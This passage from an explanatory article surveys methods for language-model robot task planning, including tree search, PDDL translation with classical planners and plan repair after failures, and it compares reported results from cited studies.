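Wherever the tree forks, the model gets the robot's latest observations and chooses a branch. Suppose the robot picks up ball A and goes to room 3. It then fails to pick up ball B because its gripper is full. The program rules out that branch, goes back to the last fork with an untried branch, and has the robot undo its actions since that fork. In this example, the robot returns to room 2 and then takes ball A to room 4.

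To see how many plans are worth sampling, suppose the description takes $D$ tokens, a plan has $M$ actions of $a$ tokens each, and the model samples $N$ plans. Asking for one action at a time takes about $MD + Ma$ tokens. The tree takes about $D + NMa + NM$, where the last term covers $N$ one-token votes on each choice. (Both methods also send the latest observations at every step, which cancels out.) The tree therefore uses fewer tokens when

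$$N < \frac{(1 - 1/M)\,D + a}{a + 1}.$$

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, this allowed up to 197 plans. They used GPT-3.5 on VirtualHome tasks and allowed up to 10 corrections:

| When an action fails | Tasks completed | Cost of the test | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace that action | 37.46% | $12.88 | 3.29 |
| Rewrite the whole plan | 37.93% | $42.55 | 3.43 |
| Go back up a tree of 25 plans | 35.30% | $3.30 | 1.85 |
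| Go back up a tree of 50 plans | 41.58% | $4.54 | 2.04 |

The paper's abstract reports 92.2% lower token use and 40.5% fewer corrections, but these figures come from different settings. The token figure is for 25 plans, which completed slightly fewer tasks than rewriting did. The correction figure is for 50 plans, which still reduced cost by 89%. The gain in success is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between runs.

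The method can't find a plan the model never sampled. Hu and colleagues analysed failures from a version without corrections and found that 54.5% of them had no correct plan in the tree. The model can also choose badly when a correct plan is there. Even after they added a known correct plan to each tree of 25 plans, only about 62% of tasks succeeded. Going back up the tree also requires actions the robot can reverse.

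### Searching with the model's suggestions

A search that proposes new actions as it goes isn't limited to the first 50 plans. One such method is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries actions in simulation and concentrates on those that turn out well. Zhao, Lee and Hsu combined it with a language model in 2023. *Scalable Task Planning via Large Language Models and Structured World Representations* (Pérez-Dattari, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as selecting the actions most relevant to the current state and goal.

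Each round of the search has four phases. In selection, the program follows the most promising actions until it reaches a state it hasn't explored. In expansion, the model proposes actions to try from there. In simulation, the model keeps choosing actions for a limited number of steps to see how well that path works. In back-propagation, the program adds the result to the record of every action that led to that state.

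During selection, the program scores each action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

and follows the action with the highest score. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the action so far, and $p(a)$ is the probability the model gives it. $N(s)$ counts visits to the state and $N(s,a)$ counts tries of the action. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

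Suppose the robot is in room 2 holding ball A, which must go to room 4. The model wrongly gives "move to 3" a probability of 0.5 and "move to 4" only 0.2. With $c = 1$, after two simulations of "move to 3" that achieve nothing, its score is $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}/3 \approx 0.24$. The score for "move to 4" is $0.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$, so the search tries the right action next. The search takes longer to try the right action when the model gives that action a lower probability.

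Kumar, Khatri and Karande (2026), in *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, a workshop paper at the planning conference ICAPS, search within one subgoal at a time. The model first splits the goal into subgoals, which it can split again. It also marks whether the robot must achieve all of them or can stop after the first success. The program then runs three rounds of search before each action. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator:

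| Method | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| One action at a time, no search | 19% |
| Subgoals, no search | 24% |
| Search, no subgoals | 28% |
| Search within each subgoal | 65% |

Subgoals and search each helped only a little on their own. They probably worked so well together partly because each simulation stopped after 10 steps, while successful runs took up to 12. A short simulation is more likely to reach a nearby subgoal than the final goal, so adding subgoals gives the search more information.

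Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that repeated searches add computation, but report only success rates. A careful search also can't make up for a bad subgoal. The robot needs a simulator because it can't undo many real actions.

### Leaving out most of the building

With four rooms and twenty balls, the ball task has 2.6 × 10¹³ states. If the goal involves only four of the balls, a planner can ignore the other sixteen and search 2,048 states instead. A language model is well suited to deciding what to ignore, since it takes only common sense to see that toothpaste doesn't matter for making coffee.

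Pérez-Dattari and colleagues have the model choose objects in two steps. The first step uses only the goal and a hierarchy of categories. To put a banana on the kitchen table, the model might pick the categories food and furniture, then the banana and the table. The second step uses the state of the house. If the banana is in a container in the fridge, the model can add the container and the fridge.

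In VirtualHome homes with about 280 objects, GPT-4o shortened the list of objects to between 9 and 22 on average, depending on the number of parts in the task. A plain Monte Carlo tree search solved no tasks when it had to consider every object. With the shorter list, it solved every task with one part, 40% of those with four, and none with five. GPT-4o solved 73% of the five-part tasks when it used the same short list and chose one permitted action at a time.

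Those figures count only tasks where the list contained everything necessary. GPT-4o failed to produce such a list for 10% to 20% of tasks, mostly because it left out an object. GPT-3.5 failed on 23% to 60%. Neither planner can recover from a missing object, because a plan can't, for example, open a fridge that isn't on the list.

*SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 explore a map of the building. The map has floors at the top, then rooms, then furniture and appliances, then movable objects. GPT-4 starts with only the top level. It can open a room to see what is inside, and close it again if nothing there is useful. For an office floor with 37 rooms (the abstract says 36), starting with the top level cut the initial description from 6,731 tokens to 878. Closing rooms kept the prompt at about the same length throughout the search.

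GPT-4 then writes a plan with steps such as "go to the kitchen", and a separate path planner works out the route. A simulator runs the plan and reports impossible actions, such as taking a banana from a closed fridge. GPT-4 can revise the plan up to five times.

| Long tasks | Right approach | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes every step, including the route | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| Path planner adds the route | 33.3% | 0% |
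| Path planner and revision (SayPlan) | 73.3% | 86.6% |

The middle column records whether the plan matched what a person would do, even if some of its actions couldn't be executed. The path planner removed errors in the route, but plans still failed for other reasons, such as missing actions. Nearly all the gain in executability came from revision. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 15 long tasks, so the smaller differences mean little.

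SayPlan sometimes failed before it reached the planning stage. GPT-4 found the right part of the map for 86.7% of simple requests and 73.3% of complex ones, whereas people found it every time. It consistently failed on requests such as "Find me a bathroom with no toilet" and had trouble with counting and distances. Rana and colleagues assume that the map already exists and that nothing has moved since it was built.

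*OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, stores a description of the building in a database that uses the same names as its PDDL files. One language model interprets the request and can ask the user questions. Others look up the relevant objects and turn the request into goals, and the planner Fast Downward finds the actions. The robot's position and the state of each object go straight from the database into PDDL, so no language model has to copy them.

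On 150 instructions in five buildings, OntoPlan completed 89% of tasks, compared with 27% for SayPlan. Both used GPT-4o. OntoPlan took 18,100 tokens per task and SayPlan 216,000. Nam and colleagues also tested OntoPlan with parts missing:

| Version | Tasks completed | Tokens per task, largest buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89% | 19,700 |
| Whole building in the prompt | 87% | 72,700 |
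| GPT-4o writes the actions | 31% | 26,900 |

Showing the model less of the building saved a lot of tokens but made almost no difference to success. Success depended on the planning stage, which includes the classical planner and the chance to revise the plan after a failure. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering, so a current model writing its own actions would probably do much better than 31%.

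All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned were executable. Most of its failures came from choosing the wrong object or place before planning began. OntoPlan also depends on a complete and accurate database, and Nam and colleagues didn't test it with cameras or other sensors.

### Splitting the task

Suppose the robot has three balls to deliver, each delivery takes four actions, and there are about four options at every step. A 12-action plan is one of

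$$4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

possible sequences. If the robot plans each delivery separately, it has only

$$3 \times 4^4 = 768$$

sequences to consider. In general, splitting a plan of length $d$ into parts of lengths $d_1, d_2, \dots$ replaces $b^d$ sequences with the sum of the $b^{d_i}$, where $b$ is the branching factor.

Planning for each ball separately helps a planner less if it remembers visited states, because such a planner never goes through all the sequences anyway. Three balls give 448 states when planned together and 20 each, or 60 in total, when planned separately. The saving grows quickly with the number of balls. Ten balls give about 14.7 million states together and 200 separately.

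These figures assume that the parts don't interfere with each other. The balls come close to that, since the robot only has to start each delivery from the room where it finished the last. Blocks often interfere, as in this well-known example:

```
Start:   C            Goal:   A
         A   B                B
                              C
```

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. If the robot works on A on B first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it works on B on C first, it can put B on C immediately, but A is then at the bottom of a stack of three. Whichever part comes first, the robot has to undo it. The shortest plan alternates between the two parts, moving C to the table, then putting B on C, then A on B.

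OntoPlan plans for one subgoal at a time, but carries each achieved subgoal into the next search. After putting A on B, it would look for a state with both A on B and B on C. The robot would take A off, put B on C and put A back. It would make five moves instead of three, but the result would be right.

This safeguard fails if an early subgoal uses up something that a later one needs. In Childsnack, for example, the robot might use the only allergy-safe bread for a child without an allergy.

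DELTA, a system from 2025, also splits the goal and has a classical planner solve each part from the state where the last one ended. In *UniPlan*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared DELTA with their own system, which plans for the whole task at once. On tasks that both solved, UniPlan's plans had 7% to 16% fewer steps, because DELTA's robot made unnecessary trips. DELTA completed 18.5% to 26.5% of tasks in that test and 13% in the test by Nam and colleagues. These low scores are weak evidence against splitting, because Ye and colleagues had to replace DELTA's first stage to run it, and they attribute its failures mainly to PDDL files that had no solution.

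Splitting can also help a model that plans without a search program. In *MLDT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split planning into three levels. The model first separates the goals, such as putting a plate in the dishwasher and a book on the shelf, then divides each goal into subtasks, and finally writes the actions for each subtask. They trained small models to do this on examples that had worked in VirtualHome.

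Llama 2 13B's average success rate across four sets of tasks was 94.25% with the three-level method and 78.25% when it was trained to write the whole plan at once. On tasks that needed 77 actions on average, models that wrote whole plans almost always failed, and the three-level method raised the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

The same method made GPT-4 much worse. With it, GPT-4 completed 32.75% of tasks overall and 3% of the long ones, while GPT-3.5 completed 85.5% and 61%. GPT-4 without the method did better than GPT-3.5 with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could already handle the full task, so the extra stages only gave errors more chances to build up. But most of GPT-4's errors came from not following the instructions, so a different prompt might have changed the result.

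### Leaving the search to a classical planner

A model can also leave the choice of actions entirely to a classical planner. *LLM+P* (2023) established this approach, as *Training the Orchestrator* describes. The model writes a PDDL problem file, the planner solves it, and the plan is translated back into ordinary language.

If the planner can't solve the file, a repair loop can fix it, but each round requires choosing which repair to try. *Training the Orchestrator* trained a small model to make this choice, using sequences of repairs that had ended in a valid plan. Using this model instead of GPT-5-mini cut the cost of these decisions from $0.18 to $0.004 per task without lowering success.

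UniPlan begins with a map of the building and photographs of each work surface. A model uses short captions to choose the places that matter for the request. A program then removes the rest of the map, leaving direct links between the chosen places and any doors on the way. A model that can read images uses the photographs to describe the objects, their states and the goal in PDDL. A program adds the robot's position and the map. Fast Downward then finds the plan with the lowest total cost, counting travel and handling.

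Ye and colleagues tested UniPlan on 50 tasks with GPT-5.2, for a robot with one or two arms and with or without closed doors. UniPlan succeeded 83.75% of the time on average. When GPT-5.2 planned directly from the same photographs and reduced map, it succeeded 17.5% to 40.5% of the time, depending on the setting. But they turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to get faster answers, so the comparison doesn't show how UniPlan would do against GPT-5.2 with reasoning on.

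Further tests show that success fell when either the model or the planner had more to handle. When the model also had to write the map and the robot's position in PDDL, success with closed doors fell from about 85% to 31%. When Ye and colleagues kept the full map for a one-armed robot with closed doors, planning time rose from 0.42 to 48 seconds. Some tasks reached the five-minute limit, and success fell from 84% to 72%.

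About 16% of runs failed even with the full system. The most common cause, in 7.5% of runs, was that the model recorded an object's state wrongly or left it out. Other runs failed because the model missed an object in a photograph, chose the wrong places on the map, or misunderstood the instruction.

### Solving the wrong problem

The planner reports errors that make a PDDL file impossible to solve, but other errors leave the file solvable. If the model records that ball A is in room 3 when it is actually in room 2, the planner will send the robot to room 3, and VAL will accept the plan.

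Rosa, Santos and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026). They gave models a correct domain file, a written description of a task and one example, and asked for the problem file. Each model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a planner, VAL and a second model that compared the file with the description. On about 60 tasks from the Planetarium test set, they also checked whether each file was logically equivalent to a reference file.

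| Model | Solvable, with a valid plan | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

At least half of GPT-4.1-mini's solvable files described a different task from the reference. The stronger models almost never made this error, at least in these simple domains. Real requests are likely to be harder, because people's descriptions of their kitchens are less complete than those in a test set.

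The results are harder to interpret for PDDL 2.1, a version that can also represent time and quantities such as fuel. With one example in the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed every check on 97% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on all of them, but only 13% and 22% of their files, respectively, matched the reference. Rosa and colleagues had no test of logical equivalence for these domains, so they compared the contents of the files after allowing for different object names. This comparison misses some equivalent files. On Planetarium, without an example, 93% of GPT-5.5's files were equivalent to the reference but only 81% matched it in this way, so a file that doesn't match needs inspection but may still be correct.

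Having a model compare the file with the request is also an unreliable safeguard. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of these verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini and agreed with only 13. The model had accepted three files that misstated the task and rejected eight that were correct. It is safer to give the model less to translate, as UniPlan and OntoPlan do by supplying the map and the robot's position directly.

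### Writing the planner once

Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026) that a model should write a solver for a whole family of tasks. People can then test the solver and run it as often as they like without calling the model again. For example, a robot that delivers balls every day could use the same solver for each delivery.

One option is to have the model write the parts of a search program, such as the function that lists the possible actions in a state and the test for whether a state meets the goal. This code can run in a tiny fraction of a second. Earlier systems called a model each time they needed to list actions or test a state. At one second per call, visiting all 14.7 million states of the ten-ball task would take 170 days. Those systems cut the search short to save calls, so they could miss plans that a full search would have found.

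A model can also write the estimate of the distance to the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp did this in 2025 for tasks written in PDDL, in separate work from their test of frontier models. For the ball task, the estimate might look like this:

```
def distance(state, goal):
    total = 0
    for ball, room in goal:
        if state.holding == ball:
            total += 2      # move, drop
        elif state.room_of(ball) != room:
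            total += 4      # move, pick up, move, drop
    return total
```

If balls A and B must go to room 4, the estimate is 8 at the start and 6 once the robot has picked up ball A. It stays at 6 if the robot then carries the ball to room 3, so the search gives that move no priority. Katz and colleagues report that estimates of this kind made the generated planners substantially more efficient.

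As long as the search uses this function's estimate only to decide where to look first, a mistake in the function slows the search but can't make it return an incorrect plan. A mistake in the list of possible actions is much worse, because the search can then return a plan that the robot can't carry out.

The model can also write a program that produces plans without search, for example by delivering one ball at a time. In the original version of this method, the model described a strategy in words, turned it into code, and corrected the code when it failed on test tasks. In some domains the strategy was wrong, so correcting the code didn't help. A later version has the model write the strategy as pseudo-code and use it to work through test tasks before writing the program. Katz and colleagues report that this made the programs much more reliable.

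Tests can miss cases. Suppose a delivery program begins by picking up the first ball, and every test starts with the gripper empty. The program could pass them all and then fail the first time the robot starts with a ball in its gripper. Checking a plan takes very little time, so VAL can check each new one and catch that failure before the robot moves.

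## What goes wrong when the plan runs on a real robot?

A robot can fail while following a plan that VAL has accepted, because a real gripper sometimes misses the object. In SayCan's tests in a real kitchen, raters approved far more plans than the robot completed.

Physical failures add up over a long plan just as a model's mistakes do. If each of the 16 actions for delivering four balls works 90% of the time, all 16 work in only

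$$0.9^{16} \approx 19\%$$

of runs. If the robot can retry each failed action once, an action fails for good only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of finishing then rises to $0.99^{16} \approx 85\%$. But the robot has to notice each failure, and the second try has to have the same chance as the first. If the robot reached for the wrong spot, it will miss again unless it reaches somewhere else.

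### Working out what has happened

A classical planner is given the state, but a real robot has to infer it from sensors, and a camera can't capture some facts. In *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotic Tasks*, Sun, Jha and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that must throw away whichever of two cups is empty. It has to lift each cup and compare the readings from a force sensor.

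In a task like this, the planner works with a belief, which gives a probability for every possible state. After the robot takes action $a$ and makes observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = C\,O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s).$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s')$ is the chance of observing $o$ in $s'$. The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

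Suppose the robot picks up ball A successfully 80% of the time, and a sensor in its gripper is right 90% of the time. If the sensor reads "holding", the robot has the ball with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 97\%.$$

If the sensor reads "empty", the robot still has the ball with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 31\%.$$

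A robot that acted on every "empty" reading would therefore often open its gripper to retry and drop a ball it was already holding. A second, independent "empty" reading would lower the 31% to about 5%, so checking again before retrying can be worthwhile.

Sun and colleagues' system, LLM-POP, has GPT-4 reason about the belief in words instead of computing these probabilities. It uses one prompt to get GPT-4's account of what information is missing and what the robot's past observations show, and another to get the next actions. They tested it on six block-moving tasks. In four, the robot had to find out which block was heavier or which was stuck to the table.

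In simulation, LLM-POP succeeded in 53 of 60 trials. Without the separate evaluation, it succeeded in 43, and the model sometimes repeated measurements it no longer needed. The full system mostly failed when the model misinterpreted observations, for example by comparing noise in the sensor's sideways readings instead of the vertical force.

### One failed grasp, three causes

Suppose the robot is in room 2 and tries to pick up ball A, but its gripper closes on nothing. The right response depends on the cause:

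| Cause | What the robot should do | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The camera placed the ball two centimetres too far left | Look again and retry | None |
| A box is in the way | Move the box, then pick up the ball | Extra actions before the pick-up |
| The ball is not in room 2 | Search for it | The rest of the plan may have to change |

The message "pick up ball A failed" fits all three, so a model that receives only that message has to guess. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models with Refined Prompting* (Guo, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-PAS, a system that first lets the robot gather more information. A planner that handles both tasks and motion writes the original plan. A small control program then runs each action and can adjust it, for example by gripping from above instead of from the front or by moving the arm to look at another part of the table.

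The control program reports a failure only after it has tried every adjustment it can make. By then it can report that the object is nowhere on the table, which is more useful than reporting that it wasn't at the expected spot.

A language model then processes the report in two steps. The first prompt contains only the problem, and the model generates a suggested solution in ordinary words. The second prompt adds that suggestion, the available actions and the state of the room, and the model generates new goals in PDDL. If the ball is missing, the new goals might be to scan the other table and the drawers. The planner works out the actions, so the model never has to write a plan.

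Guo and colleagues tested the goals on ten cases of a missing object, five of a blocked action, such as heating bread in a microwave that is already full, and five of an unexpected change, such as an apple getting dirty on its way to the fridge. These are the success rates with GPT-4:

| Method | Missing object | Blocked action | Unexpected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts (LLM-PAS) | 100% | 96% | 100% |
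| One prompt | 70% | 44% | 100% |
| ProgPrompt | 76% | 62% | 58% |
| Inner Monologue | 68% | 28% | 64% |

In this test, experts judged whether the goals would solve the problem, and no robot moved, even in simulation. None of the prompts included examples of similar problems, which may have hurt ProgPrompt and Inner Monologue more because they require answers in a strict format.

When the search for a missing object failed, the model tended to generate repeated searches of the same area, which could leave the robot stuck. A record of the places already searched would help, as long as the model used it.

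In a full simulated run, Guo and colleagues moved a cube from one table to another after the robot had made its plan. The robot searched around the first table, reported that the cube was missing, received new goals and picked the cube up from the second table. They tested only one scene, so there is no success rate.

### Sending each error to the right level

*CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023) splits plan repair between a rule-based program and GPT-4. The program handles routine errors. For example, if the plan has the robot put down a bottle it isn't holding, the program inserts the missing action of picking it up.

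CoPAL sends other errors back to GPT-4, including misspelled object names, attempts to pour into a full glass, and physical problems such as an object out of reach. It finds the physical problems by simulating several ways to carry out each action. For example, a two-armed robot could pick up a bottle with either hand, using either of two grips. If all four combinations fail, CoPAL sends GPT-4 the reason the best one failed and a suggested fix.

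Joublin and colleagues tested CoPAL on a simulated robot bartender that had to make ten different cocktails. Only 5.7% of GPT-4's first plans could run without correction. The rule-based program raised this to 34.8%. When GPT-4 was also told the reason for each failure and could replan up to five times, every plan eventually became executable.

Execution feedback didn't make the drinks more accurate. The robot made the right drink in about 87% of executable runs, with little difference between versions of the system. The other runs had mistakes such as leaving the triple sec out of a Cosmopolitan, which causes no collision and violates no precondition.

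In Blocksworld, the simulation replaced written preconditions. If the plan put a block on one that was already covered, the simulator reported a collision and GPT-4 revised the plan. The success rate was 83% with three blocks and 73% on a mixture of tasks with three to five blocks. Replacing PDDL with a physics simulation makes the system easier to adapt to a new kind of task, but GPT-4 still has to solve the planning problem.

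### Undoing part of a plan

By the time a robot discovers an error, its actions may have made the error harder to fix. In an example from *SDA-PLANNER* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a robot can't take a tomato from the fridge because it is still holding a pan. This is the same kind of mistake as trying to pick up ball B while holding ball A.

The error appears at action 7, but its source is action 3, when the robot picked up the pan. To find the source, SDA-Planner uses a graph of what each action requires and changes. It looks for the most recent action after which the required fact stopped being true:

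$$t_{\text{source}} = \max\{t < t_{\text{error}} : s_{t-1} = v,\ s_t \ne v\}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the relevant part of the state after action $t$, and $v$ is the value the failed action needs. In the example, $s$ is what the robot is holding and $v$ is "nothing".

Action 2 was only to find the pan, so the planner includes it in the part to rebuild. The planner also includes action 8, which involves the same objects. The robot closes the fridge and puts down the pan to undo what it has done since action 2. A language model suggests corrective actions, and a search program arranges them with the original ones so that every precondition holds. The rest of the plan stays the same.

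CAPE, by contrast, adds a step where the failure happened, which can leave an earlier mistake uncorrected. SDA-Planner does something similar only when the state matches the plan but the action still fails, or when a simple preparatory step is missing.

Some actions can't be undone. If the robot has already sliced a loaf of bread, SDA-Planner leaves the bread sliced and skips the slicing step when it runs the repaired plan. This works if the goal required sliced bread, but it can't help if the robot sliced the wrong loaf.

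Shen and colleagues compared three ways of replanning in ALFRED, a simulator of household tasks. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, for all three.

| Method | Tasks completed | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Replan from the current step | 35.66% | 3.63 |
| Start again with a new plan | 39.31% | 2.24 |
| Rebuild the affected part (SDA-Planner) | 41.27% | 3.06 |

The lead over starting again is only two percentage points, but the test gave restarting an advantage that it wouldn't have in a real kitchen. Shen and colleagues reset the simulated home by hand before each new plan, so restarting never had to deal with the results of earlier mistakes. However, each method ran with a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the difference.

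SDA-Planner also depends on its graph. A language model can write the graph from general knowledge, but if the model leaves out a dependency, the planner may trace an error to the wrong action or to none at all.

### When the same impossible action keeps coming back

A model can write a valid command that the robot can never carry out. *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) describes how such commands can trap a self-correcting loop. Its system, BrainBody-LLM, uses one model to write a plan in ordinary words and a second to turn each step into a robot command. When a command fails, the first model receives the error message and rewrites the plan from that step onwards.

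If no command fits a step, the second model can skip it by writing "pass". It did this for "wait for the toast to be ready", which a simpler method based on matching words had turned into a command to drink the toaster. Skipping keeps the loop from getting stuck on steps the robot has no command for.

When the robot has the action but physical conditions prevent it, such as when a cube is out of reach, the first model may write the same step again and receive the same error until it runs out of rounds. Bhat and colleagues call this oscillation. They suggest giving the model more information about the scene, such as where everything is, so that it can identify why the action can't work.

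When the rounds run out, BrainBody-LLM moves on to the next step. A robot that failed to pick up ball A would still go to room 4 and try to drop the ball.

A simple safeguard would be to record each failed action and the state in which it failed. The program could allow a second or third try, in case the gripper had merely slipped, and then reject the action until something relevant changed.

Bhat and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on each of ten tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. Feedback raised the success rate from 38% to 54%, and allowing more than three rounds brought no further gain. ProgPrompt reached 42% with the same model.

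However, the average share of goal conditions that GPT-4 met barely changed, from 70% without feedback to 69% with it. Since more runs met every condition, the runs that still failed must have ended further from their goals on average, so feedback can make some attempts worse even though it helps others succeed.

The choice of model made a large difference in seven simulated tasks with a robot arm, five of which included objects or positions the arm couldn't reach. GPT-4 completed all seven tasks, PaLM 2 completed three, and GPT-3.5 completed two. GPT-3.5 often failed to correct its plan even after receiving the error message.

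### Learning from a failed attempt

Another way to avoid repeating mistakes is to review the whole attempt before trying again. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FISRF*, adjust this review according to how far the robot got. They measure the difficulty of correcting attempt $t$ as

$$D_t = 1 - \frac{g_t + r_t}{2},$$

where $g_t$ is the share of subgoals achieved and $r_t$ is the share of necessary objects that the robot reached. The improvement since the last attempt is

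$$M_t = \frac{D_{t-1} - D_t}{1 - D_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose a task has two subgoals and four necessary objects. On its first attempt, the robot achieves one subgoal and reaches one object, so $D_1 = 0.625$. This is above 0.5, so the system queries a "mentor", a language model that can look up advice drawn from earlier successful examples.

If the robot reaches three objects on its second attempt but still achieves only one subgoal, $D_2$ falls to 0.375 and the improvement is 67%. The system then summarises what worked and continues without the mentor. If the improvement were 50% or less, it would try to learn from the failure and ask the mentor again.

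Liang and colleagues tested FISRF on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based simulator. They compared it with Reflexion and with FCRF, an earlier method that adjusts how much the model reflects but has no mentor. These are the results with Gemini 2.5:

| Method | Tasks completed | Initial failures recovered | Correction rounds per recovered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 85.1% | 64.3% | 4.79 |
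| FCRF | 87.3% | 69.6% | 3.15 |
| FISRF | 94.8% | 87.5% | 1.71 |
| FISRF without the mentor | 82.9% | 63.5% | 4.2 |

Judging by the percentages in the first three rows, each method began with the same 56 failures. FISRF recovered 49 of them and FCRF recovered 39. But without the mentor, FISRF did worse than either of the older methods, so its advantage seems to come mainly from the stored advice rather than from a better way of reflecting.

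The method also requires a count of the subgoals the robot has achieved. A text simulator can supply the exact count, but a physical robot has to estimate it from sensor data, which brings back the problem of missing or unreliable progress signals.

### Waiting for the model

Every request to a model takes time, and the robot may stand still while it waits. In the CoPAL tests, GPT-4 took about 16 seconds to write an outline and another 15 to turn it into actions. A first plan and five replans would take about three minutes. The rule-based repairs were 10 to 100 times faster than generating a plan, so using them wherever possible greatly reduced the wait.

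The room can also change while the model is working. If someone moves ball A during a 31-second replan, the new plan may be wrong when the robot receives it. The robot could check the relevant facts again just before it acts, but that takes time too.

Joublin and colleagues suggest starting to replan while the robot carries out steps that are still valid. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a later Google model that processes live video and plans the next step while the robot performs the current one. A separate program controls the robot's movements. This is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into motor commands.

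Planning ahead like this requires the model to recognise when an action is finished. In one of Google's tests, ER 2 had to identify which of a task's five stages a video frame showed, and it was right 57.4% of the time. In another, it had to find a particular moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of a second hardly matters when a robot puts down a box, but it could make a cup overflow.

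### How much testing has been physical?

Most of the numbers so far come from simulators. The physical tests of these systems were much smaller:

| System | Test on a physical robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-POP | Six block-moving tasks, five trials each | 28 of 30 trials succeeded |
| BrainBody-LLM | Arranging cubes in a plus sign | Completed in a demonstration |
| LLM-PAS | Putting a cube in a bowl that already held another | Completed in a demonstration |
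| CoPAL | Making a pizza with soft imitation ingredients | No success rate reported |
| FISRF | Handling kitchen items with a two-armed mobile robot | No success rate reported |

A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that fails four times out of five still has a 20% chance of succeeding on a single try. Even five successes out of five can be misleading, because a robot with a 55% success rate would achieve that about one time in 20.

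LLM-POP has the strongest result in the table. It did slightly better on the physical robot than in simulation, where it succeeded in 88% of trials. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the real arm's accurate controller and steadier force readings. They also put printed markers on the blocks so the robot could locate them easily. Bhat and colleagues went further and gave BrainBody-LLM the positions of all the objects. These trials therefore tested planning and movement more than object recognition in a cluttered room.

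The demonstrations show that models can find sensible ways around physical obstacles. In one CoPAL pizza run, the robot couldn't reach an ingredient because a salt container was in the way, so GPT-4 had it put the salt on a shelf. Later, GPT-4 had the robot put down a bottle of tomato sauce to free its left hand for the olives. But a plausible plan can still lead to a collision. During the InversePrompt tests, GPT-4o-mini approved an impossible action and the arm hit two blocks.

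Google's models are newer and were tested more broadly. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which plans tasks and detects whether they succeeded. Hansen and Xu compared it with ER 2 in three settings: a real robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a simulated robot controlled the same way, and a robot operated remotely by a person. ER 2 did better in all three, but Hansen and Xu don't give the number of trials.

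Running the plan with a human operator helps separate planning errors from movement errors. A task can fail even with a skilled operator if the planner asks for the wrong object. If the task fails only when a model controls the arm, the plan may have been fine. Google has also been working on control, and in November it released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous and reliable. Better control makes each action more likely to work, but it doesn't correct a plan that tells the robot to fetch the wrong ball.
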